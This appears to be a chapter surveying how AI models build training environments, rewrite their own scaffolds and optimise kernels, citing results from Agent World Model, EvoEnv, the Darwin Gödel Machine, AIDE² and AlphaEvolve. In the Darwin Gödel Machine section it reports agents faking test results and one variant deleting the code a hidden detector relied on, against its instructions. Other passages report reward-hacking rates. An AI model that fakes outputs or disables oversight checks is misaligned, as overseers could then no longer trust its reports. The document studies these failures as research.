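Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 environments with a procedure they call Agent World Model. It follows the order in which people often build software, starting with what users want:

1. Scenarios: from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 proposes more sites and apps. Filters keep those in which users change records, so a shop qualifies but a news site does not, and remove near-duplicates.
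2. Tasks: GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario. An agent must be able to do them with tools alone, without clicking through pages.
3. Database: GPT-5 works out which tables the tasks require and fills them with sample records, so that every task is possible from the start.
4. Tools: GPT-5 writes a specification of the tools and then the Python code behind them.
5. Checks: for each task, GPT-5 writes a program that compares the database before and after a rollout. During training, GPT-5 reads the program's findings and the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

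Software runs each piece of code as soon as GPT-5 writes it. If the code crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. More than 85% of the code worked the first time. The average environment had 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. GPT-5 cost about $57 per 100 environments, or roughly $570 for the full set.

The team then trained three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Because their resources were limited, they used only 526 of the environments, with 3,315 tasks. Training lasted up to 96 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks. It got a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0.1 for completing part of it. A badly formatted tool call ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

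The table shows the results for the 8-billion-weight model on three benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench tests it on customer service tasks, and MCP-Universe tests it on tasks that use real services such as maps and financial data. EnvScaler is another system that writes environments as code, starting from existing tasks.

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
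|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| Same tasks, simulated by GPT-5 | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
| EnvScaler | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| Agent World Model | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

The other two models also improved on all three benchmarks, although one gain was only half a point. EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench, perhaps because its starting tasks overlap with that benchmark.

Most of the improvement was on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls and 1.1 points on those that need the most. It still failed nearly nine out of ten tasks on MCP-Universe.

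GPT-5 is also much stronger than the models it helped to train. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) classes this arrangement as distillation, not self-evolution. "Distillation" is a loose term here, because the smaller models learned from their own attempts and never copied GPT-5's answers. But the objection is a good one, since the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 could write environments that would improve GPT-5 itself.

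### Simulated environments

A language model can simulate an environment instead of writing code for it. Given what has happened so far, the model generates what the tool would probably return. This takes no programming, and it can cover private software or actions that nobody could undo. But if the agent cancels an order, the simulator may later show it as active, whereas an environment that runs as code would keep it cancelled. Every step also requires another call to a model.

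Wang and colleagues compared training environments written in code with environments simulated by GPT-5, using the same tasks and tools for both. The code environments did better for all three models on all three benchmarks.

GPT-5 had no special training as a simulator, however. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen team trained simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, phones, search engines and other systems. The larger simulator, with 397 billion weights, then simulated 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant for everyday digital work. Training in these environments raised a smaller agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the gain depended on the simulator's specialised training.

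On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step work in 32 applications, the agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 after ordinary training in the specialised simulator. It rose to 36.1 when the simulator also received instructions describing the hidden state of each environment and the errors to introduce. The Qwen team had produced these instructions from recordings of agents in real environments, so the method still required real environments.

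For web search, the team had the simulator generate fictional worlds, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. The search results had to "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open pages and compare them. The agent reached 50.3 on a search benchmark, while one trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. This difference is better evidence for controlling the difficulty than for simulation itself, because the live search results were not made deliberately incomplete. An agent with 397 billion weights, the same size as the largest simulator, also improved, from 70.1 to 74.0. A simulator may therefore help a model of its own size, though all these figures come from the developer.

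Learning to simulate environments also made a model a better agent. A Qwen model was trained only to predict what an environment would return, without calling any tools, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3 to 39.6. Records of an environment can therefore be useful even if no agent practises in it again.

### Software repair and self-set tasks

A code repository already contains most of an environment for training the bug-fixing model. Its history includes old bugs, the edits that fixed them and often the tests that came with those edits. The version just before a fix is the starting state, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it serve as the scorer. Much of the remaining work is tedious setup, such as installing the right libraries and getting old tests to run. A language model could do this work, and could also create new bugs by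 breaking working code.

*AutoGym* (2026) cites SWE-Gym, a collection of software engineering environments, as evidence that agents improve by training in executable environments with checkable rewards. It also criticises such systems for typically setting a task before establishing that it has a valid solution. A real bug that someone has fixed has a known solution, but a bug that a model invents may not. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, requires the model to write a reference solution and rejects the environment if that solution fails the model's own tests.

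Keeping only the tasks whose reference solution passes the checks is a useful filter, but it can select for bad tests. Suppose a model writes 100 tasks. Ten have checks that accept any answer, the other 90 have sound checks, and the model's reference solutions are right one time in ten. All ten tasks with useless checks survive, along with nine of the others, so the share of tasks with useless checks rises from 10% to 53%.

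Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) found this problem with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*. The model explored a set of tools and then wrote an instruction, a checking program, an example solution and three wrong answers. When the filter required only that the checking program run, 47.7% of the tasks passed. Requiring the example solution to pass the check reduced this to 9.5%, but overly lenient checks became more common. Also requiring the program to reject the wrong answers left 5.2% of the tasks and eliminated false passes in a sample of 50 rollouts.

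Many of the remaining tasks were still impossible, usually because the instruction left out a necessary detail. The model might write "Help me return one of my latest orders" without specifying which order.

After Llama trained on 800 of its own tasks, its average success rate in four tool-using environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. With an earlier method, in which the model judged its own attempts without a checking program, the rate reached only 12.9%. This version used no stronger model, so it is a clearer case of self-improvement than Agent World Model. But people had built the tools and databases, and Llama wrote only the tasks and checks. Llama mostly acquired skills specific to each environment. In flight booking, its success rate rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%.

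### Why difficulty matters

If a model passes a task with probability p and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is p. The square of the reward is the same as the reward, so its average is also p, and the variance is:

p − p² = p(1 − p)

If a model fixes a bug with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. The model learns nothing from bugs that it always or never fixes, because the variance is then zero.

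Group relative policy optimisation divides by the standard deviation, which makes the overall size of the advantages similar in any group with both passes and failures. The success rate then matters mainly because it determines how often a group is mixed. For n attempts, the chance is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that eight attempts are mixed |
|---|---|---|
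| 1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |

In Agent World Model, the two smaller Qwen models never solved about a quarter of their training tasks. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the tasks were challenging, but the models can't have learned much from tasks they never solved. Some of those tasks were probably impossible because of bugs.

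A generator therefore has to make harder environments as the learner improves. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) does this by making command-line environments harder in small steps. In *Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments*, one model both designs and solves environments, and gets a reward for designing ones near the limit of what it can solve. *Agent-World* (2026) changes the agent and its environments together over several rounds of training.

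### EvoEnv and the gap between writing and solving

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoEnv, a Tencent system in which one model writes environments and solves problems in them. Each environment is a Python program that generates new problems, computes or checks the answers and scores the model's responses. The model started with ten examples and no outside collection of questions and answers.

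Shi and colleagues argue that a model can keep learning from environments it writes only as long as it can write programs that produce or check answers it cannot reliably find by reasoning in words. For instance, it may be able to program a search for the shortest route through a network but make mistakes when it tries to find the route without the program. Other problems are easier to check than to solve, such as finding a number's prime factors or finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. A program can create the list problem by choosing several numbers, adding them up and hiding them in a longer list.

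The program doesn't change once it enters training, so the scorer doesn't get worse as the model's answers change. This avoids the main weakness of R-Zero, which relied on majority votes. But the gap depends partly on the solver having to reason in words. An agent that could run code would program the route search, though large versions of the hidden-numbers problem would remain hard.

Before admitting an environment, EvoEnv tests its code and has the model review it three times. A single rejection excludes the environment. The model gets no reward for passing the review, so training does not push it to write environments that merely look convincing. The model then attempts eight problems from the environment, which is admitted only if the model solves at least one and fails at least one.

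The reward for writing an environment is highest when the solver's success rate, a, is 30%:

exp(−(a − 0.3)² ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly the reward falls on either side of the target. A target of 50% would give a slightly higher variance at first, but the environment would become too easy sooner. If the success rate rises by 40 points, the variance is still 0.21 when starting from 30%, but only 0.09 when starting from 50%. EvoEnv also rewards environments that differ from earlier ones, and eventually retires each environment from training.

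The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Fixed mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Hand-written environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models, with gains of 2.2 to 3.9 points. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because training on fixed problems lowered the scores by 3 to 8 points. That drop could reflect unsuitable training settings as well as the problems themselves.

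The Thinking model gained an average of 2.4 points on seven of the benchmarks. The gain fell to 0.5 points without the rewards for valid, suitably difficult environments, and to 0.6 without the reward for novelty.

The Instruct model wrote 840 accepted environments in 100 training steps, and it got better at writing them. The share that passed a late stage of validation rose from 42.4% in the first ten steps to 63.0% in the last ten. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can get better at producing its own training. But EvoEnv rewarded that skill directly, and the higher pass rate does not show that the later environments taught the model more than the earlier ones.

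### Environments as capability multipliers

An environment can multiply capability because a model writes it once and many rollouts can use it, including those of later models. Agent World Model ran 96 training steps of 1,024 rollouts each, for a total of about 98,000, or about 187 for each of the 526 environments. Each environment cost about 57 cents to write at GPT-5's prices. The next Qwen model could train in the same environments without GPT-5 writing anything new.

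This advantage does not last indefinitely. The hand-written environments in the EvoEnv comparison slightly improved the Instruct model but lowered the stronger Thinking model's score by more than three points. An environment stays useful for stronger models only if its author can raise the difficulty.

Bugs reduce the multiplier further. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the Agent World Model environments, it found bugs in 74 of them and judged 14% of their tasks impossible, compared with 57% for EnvScaler. A bug in an early step can also spread, since the tools depend on the database and the checks depend on both. Deshpande makes a similar criticism of systems in which agents write every component.

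A flawed scorer can do more damage than a bug that stops the task, because reusing the scorer gives the model more chances to learn reward hacking. GPT-5's checking programs were not reliable enough to use alone. The smallest Qwen model scored 55.7 on BFCLv3 when the programs alone determined the reward, 51.9 when GPT-5 judged without them, and 64.5 with both. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 rollouts five times each, and its verdicts differed on about 9% of them.

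More rollouts can't make up for too little variety in the tasks. Training the smallest model in only 10 of the Agent World Model environments made it much worse, while training it in 100 improved it and training it in 526 improved it further. Zhou and colleagues found that with 200 tasks, extra rollouts raised Llama's training scores but slightly lowered its test scores. EvoEnv's collection is also less varied than its size suggests, since 68% of the generated environments involved number theory.

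Computing power limits how much anyone can reuse an environment. Wang and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars writing 1,000 environments, but they lacked the computing power to train in all of them. Reducing the cost of writing environments therefore helps most when environments are scarcer than computing power.

Practice in generated environments does not always transfer to real work. Agent World Model left out situations in which the agent should refuse to act, and its rewards encouraged tool use. After training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for recognising when no tool was suitable fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Covering such situations could fix this fault, but it is unclear whether data about real work will remain a bottleneck.

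Some AI developers say they use models to build training environments. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek described a system that created thousands of executable environments for DeepSeek-V3.2, and a team at Alibaba's Tongyi described a similar one for supervised fine-tuning. Neither released its system. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team reports that it continuously generates tasks and has agents carry them out, then trains its simulators on the recordings. The team presents simulation as a complement to real environments, not as a way to save money.

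These developers have automated much of the work of making environments, but that doesn't mean each new model makes better ones for the next. Agent World Model made its environments with a fixed procedure, and the Qwen models trained in them didn't write any. Wang and colleagues leave having trained models write new environments to future work.

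## Scaffolds that models rewrite for themselves

A better scaffold helps a model immediately, without changing its weights, while a better training environment helps only after someone trains a model in it. Suppose the bug-fixing model has an editing tool that can only replace whole files. To change one line of a 2,000-line program, the model has to write out the other 1,999 lines as well, and it sometimes gets one wrong. With a tool that replaces a single piece of text, the same model would fix more bugs.

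When a model rewrites a scaffold, the usual loop has three steps:

1. A model reads the records of failed attempts and proposes a change to the agent's prompts, tools or control code.
2. Software runs the changed agent on a set of tasks and scores the results.
3. If the new version does well enough, the software keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Otherwise it drops the change.

People choose the tasks and write the procedure, and a machine computes the score, so this loop meets all three conditions for a narrow route.

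Some scaffolds do better mainly by using more computing power, for instance by making several attempts to fix each bug and choosing the best. A fair comparison therefore has to give each scaffold the same amount.

### Gains measured in training compute

People designed the first generation of these improvements by hand. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit in which to compare them. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement:

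compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the computing power used to train the original model, and C′ is the amount needed to train a model that does equally well without the enhancement. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

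Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5. Some needed fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step needed no fine-tuning and had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, though it made the model about ten times as expensive to run. There was little evidence on more elaborate scaffolds. An agent called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark, at about 80 times the running cost, and two other methods had too little data for an estimate.

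The tenfold gain from LATS applies to one benchmark, while extra training tends to improve a model at nearly everything. The gain therefore isn't directly comparable to a normal year of progress, which multiplies effective computing power by nine in the example from Anthropic's policy. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' published results and did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

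Since then, researchers have had models search for better scaffolds. The main experiments report benchmark scores, which don't convert easily into equivalent compute.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required are practically impossible for a language model agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing whole files. It builds up an archive of variants by repeating five steps:

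1. Software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent adds this improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
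5. Software adds the new agent to the archive if it still works, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent is proportional to this weight, where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. This lets the system pursue changes whose benefits appear only later. The ancestry of the best agent included two versions that had scored below their parents.

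Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model throughout. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent could replace individual pieces of text, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to choose among them. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, a separate run with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

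Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler versions of the system. The table gives each version's best score on the tasks used in the search, where the starting agent scored 20.0% and 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

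In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system search for a scaffold that would stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up test runs. The model sometimes wrote out passing results without running any tests. The original scaffold put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool, and a hidden program searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that it had faked the tool's output. One variant cheated by deleting the code that wrote the markers, though its instructions said to leave them alone. It got a perfect score because the program could no longer detect faked output, even though the model could still make up test results.

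This was reward hacking through the scaffold, without any training. It happened more often when the agents could see the detector's code. Another variant scored 1.67 out of 2 by removing some of the imaginary tool use, so selecting by score alone would have favoured the variant that cheated.

### AIDE²

AIDE² applies the same idea to an agent that does AI engineering. The company Weco AI announced it on 14 July 2026, and Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described it in full that September in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. All of them work at Weco, which also built the human-tuned agent used for comparison, so the results are the company's claims about its own system.

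AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a given task, such as training a model or designing an algorithm, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop grades it on separate private data. This makes it harder for a rewrite to succeed by exploiting the public score, and the fixed budget keeps it from succeeding just by spending more.

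The inner agent started as a pared-down version of AIDE, an earlier agent for machine-learning engineering, and ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Over eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, the first at step 2 and the last at step 85. They included a new way to choose which solution to work on next and ways to compress the agent's growing memory. The inner agent's average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

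Choosing the best of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate a gain, so the tests on unseen tasks are better evidence. Weco used four benchmarks that had played no part in the search: algorithm contests, machine-learning competitions, research codebases and a weather-forecasting model. The final agent matched or beat the human-tuned one on all four, but an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on the machine-learning competitions and the weather model.

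The weather test, a single task, was the furthest from the tasks used in the search. Both evolved agents found the same family of improvements to the model's calculations in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the human-tuned one each found something comparable at most once. On a separate set of kernel-writing tasks, reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the human-tuned agent, although nobody had selected for less reward hacking.

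Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post, presented the result as eight days of self-improvement beating two years of expert work. That comparison is misleading because the eight days of progress relied partly on those two years of work. The human-tuned agent wrote all the rewrites, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than the one inside the agents it was improving.

AI developers have begun to use similar loops. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, MiniMax had its M2.7 model improve a model's coding performance over more than 100 unattended rounds, analysing failures, changing code and keeping or discarding each change. MiniMax reported a 30% gain on its internal tests.

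### Changing scaffolds and weights together

A system can also alternate between rewriting a scaffold and training the model inside it. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a May study from the company Hexo Labs, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve agents built on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. After each run, Claude read the full record and chose whether to rewrite the scaffold or train a small set of additional weights. It rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled, then switched to training.

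The three tasks were to identify the criminal charge in a Chinese legal case, speed up a kernel used to predict protein structures, and remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Starting scaffold | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weights | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
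| Kernel speed | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Gene data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Combining scaffold changes with training beat changing the scaffold alone on all three tasks. But there was no comparison with training alone, so the results don't show how much the scaffold changes contributed to the final scores. On the kernel task, nearly all the gain came after training began.

The legal result is also less impressive than it looks. Much of the improvement from scaffold changes came from building a conventional text classifier, which needs no legal reasoning from the language model. The later training scored the model's programs on the same test cases used for the final result, so the result may be lower than 70.1% on new cases.

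Hebbar and colleagues argue that training taught the models things that no scaffold could. The gene data are a weak example of this, because the gain there came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative values. A person could easily have added those lines to the scaffold, although the search had failed to find them.

### Gains that don't carry over

A search can fit a scaffold too closely to the tasks used in the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, the score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only a little above the starting agent's 20.0%. But the best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score, so some of the changes also helped on a different benchmark.

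Changing the model produced an even more mixed result:

| Benchmark used in the search | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
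| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On Polyglot, the gain almost vanished with models that had started out stronger. The evolved scaffold may have compensated for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simpler scaffolds are now enough for better models on some coding benchmarks, but they expect tools, outside memory and parallel work to remain useful for harder tasks. On SWE-bench, however, the newer Claude model gained more from the evolved scaffold than the model used to find it, possibly because stronger models can make better use of a scaffold.

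The search also tends to run out of useful feedback. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes how self-editing agents slow down or stall once a fixed test can no longer detect further improvement. They then need harder tests to keep improving, much as a model in training needs harder environments.

### Whether a better scaffold is a better improver

The best evidence that scaffold changes can be recursive comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which modified agents make further changes. When the starting agent made every change instead, the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0%. The share of new agents that could still edit code was 32.5%, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Luck is unlikely to explain the similar gap on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

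But o1 still decided what to change in the full system. The evolved agents were better at programming the changes, which is a narrower skill than knowing which changes to make. That skill carries over easily here because the agents' task was also programming. Outside programming, the original system scored close to zero without manual adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*.

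The "hyperagents" in that article combine the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, so the agent can rewrite both. Their score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established fixed system. Their score for writing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Both starting scores were so low that some of the gain probably came from fixing basic faults. On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original system, so making the improvement procedure editable brought no clear advantage there.

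A good score may also fail to predict which agent will produce the best successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports a mismatch between agents' coding scores and their potential for further improvement. Their system therefore judges an agent by how well all its descendants do. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*, the system solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. If the mismatch is common, rising scores don't show that the agents are getting better at improving themselves.

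Weco put an evolved agent in charge of the outer loop to test directly whether it was better at proposing rewrites than the human-tuned agent. It kept producing accepted rewrites, but Srikanth and colleagues could not tell whether it did better, because both loops are noisy and enough repeat runs would have been too expensive. The main run can't answer the question either, because the same human-tuned agent proposed every rewrite.

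### Testing a model in one scaffold

Even a single round of scaffold improvement can undermine an inability argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench in the starting scaffold, slightly below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 59.5% in the evolved scaffold, compared with the older model's 50.0%. A developer who had tested both models only in the starting scaffold would have missed most of what the newer one could do, and that it was more capable.

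Clymer and colleagues had already warned that a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for a task. Automated search worsens this problem because the model under test can help find a better scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have automated AI research, but it made the changes that raised its own score by 30 points. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which needs no separate search because it changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task.

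Speed also matters, because training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one model can follow another. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that repeatedly enhancing the same model might avoid this delay, though they consider it unclear how far this could go. The searches described here took one to two weeks, so a company could run several within the three-month period that Anthropic asked its staff about.

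Nearly all the tasks had an automatic score, and people chose what to improve, so these gains don't show that a better scaffold gives a model general research ability. But a developer that tests a model in only one scaffold may underestimate how well it could write kernels or training code.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous. It is hard to know how large the buffer should be, because gains from scaffolds can vary widely. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an evolved scaffold added 1.2 points on one programming benchmark and 40.5 on another.

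## Kernels and training code optimised by models

Unlike a better scaffold, a faster kernel barely changes a model's answers. It raises capability only indirectly, by freeing chip time that the developer could use to train the next model on more text, run more experiments or do more inference (running a finished model).

Kernels are one part of the training code. The rest loads data, divides work among the chips and updates the weights. A model can speed up these parts too, but some changes to them also affect what the next model learns.

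### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how Google DeepMind had its Gemini models speed up Gemini's own training. To optimise a kernel, the system works like this:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that returns a score, such as running time.
2. Software picks an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
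3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code. In the original system, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote fewer, better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, starting with small tests so that it can reject bad proposals cheaply.
5. Software saves promising programs in the database, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the highest scorers, and the loop starts again.

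FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used millions of proposals from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from strong ones. On one mathematical task, AlphaEvolve did worse when every proposal started from the original program. It also did worse when it used only a small language model, so a stronger model makes the same search more effective.

The kernel that Google optimised multiplies large matrices. These don't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles. Small tiles make the chip fetch the same data repeatedly, while large ones may not fit. The best size depends on the chip, the surrounding operations and the shapes of the matrices.

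AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the tile size, using half of the matrix shapes Google had collected from the kernel's users. The team tested the rule on the other half. The rule couldn't make the answers wrong, because it changed only how the kernel divided the work. Compared with a rule written by experts, it made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

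Novikov and colleagues write that the search took days and replaced several months of engineering. Google DeepMind claimed in its public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the search saved weeks.

AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup in a kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the text. This helped with inference for one widely used model. Its new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of computing capacity across Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a future Google chip, though other design software independently found the same improvement.

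Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next chips. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up the training and running of its models about fourfold. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Klarna and Schrödinger probably started with code that had more room for improvement than Google's.

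AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July, so companies no longer have to build such a search themselves (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

### How much a faster kernel speeds up training

Gemini's training time fell by much less than the kernel's because the rest of the run took as long as before. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the effect on the whole. If a part takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast:

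speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose kernels take 40% of a training run and become 1.5 times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.15

Even infinitely fast kernels would leave the other 60% of the work, so the whole run could be at most 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. The table applies this to a run that originally took 56 days, like Olmo 3's.

| Speed-up of the kernels | Speed-up of the run | Length of the run |
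|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 56 days |
| 1.5 times | 1.15 | 48.5 days |
| 4 times | 1.43 | 39.2 days |
| 52 times | 1.65 | 34.0 days |
| Infinite | 1.67 | 33.6 days |

Repeating the same improvement also helps less each time. Once kernels are 1.5 times as fast, they take 31% of the shorter run, so making them 1.5 times as fast again makes the whole run only 1.11 times as fast.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the most Google could have gained by speeding up its kernel. If making the kernel 1.23 times as fast shortened the run by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time, so reducing its running time to zero would have saved only that 5%. In the example from Anthropic's policy, effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year. At that rate, it takes less than two days to gain the equivalent of a 1% saving.

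Amdahl's law limits how much optimising one part can speed up a training run, but a model can go on to optimise the other parts. If it made the kernels, the data loading and the communication between chips all 1.5 times as fast, the whole run would be 1.5 times as fast. A small gain from optimising one part is therefore weak evidence about how much a model could achieve by optimising all the training code.

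### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives every new Claude model a task that covers more than kernels. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It can rewrite, run and time the code repeatedly.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, on average, in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

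Anthropic warns that these figures are not real-world training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Speed-ups also multiply, so four successive changes that each made the code 2.7 times as fast would together make it about 53 times as fast.

Code for training leading models leaves much less room for speed-ups. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model used about 40% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed. If the calculations stayed the same, perfect code could have made that run at most 2.5 times as fast. A 52-fold speed-up without changing the calculations is possible only if the original code uses less than 2% of the maximum. A model could speed up training further by changing the calculations, for instance by using less precise numbers, but then someone would have to check whether the trained model was still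 as good.

The human figure also covers only a few hours' work. It doesn't show how fast the code could run after an expert had worked on it for a month, and engineers at AI companies spend far longer than that on their most expensive training runs.

The comparison between models is more informative, because they all worked on the same task. In less than a year, Claude models went from roughly matching a human's result to far exceeding it. But Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5, a later model, well below its human engineers. A model can therefore be superhuman at speeding up training code and still fail tests of general research ability.

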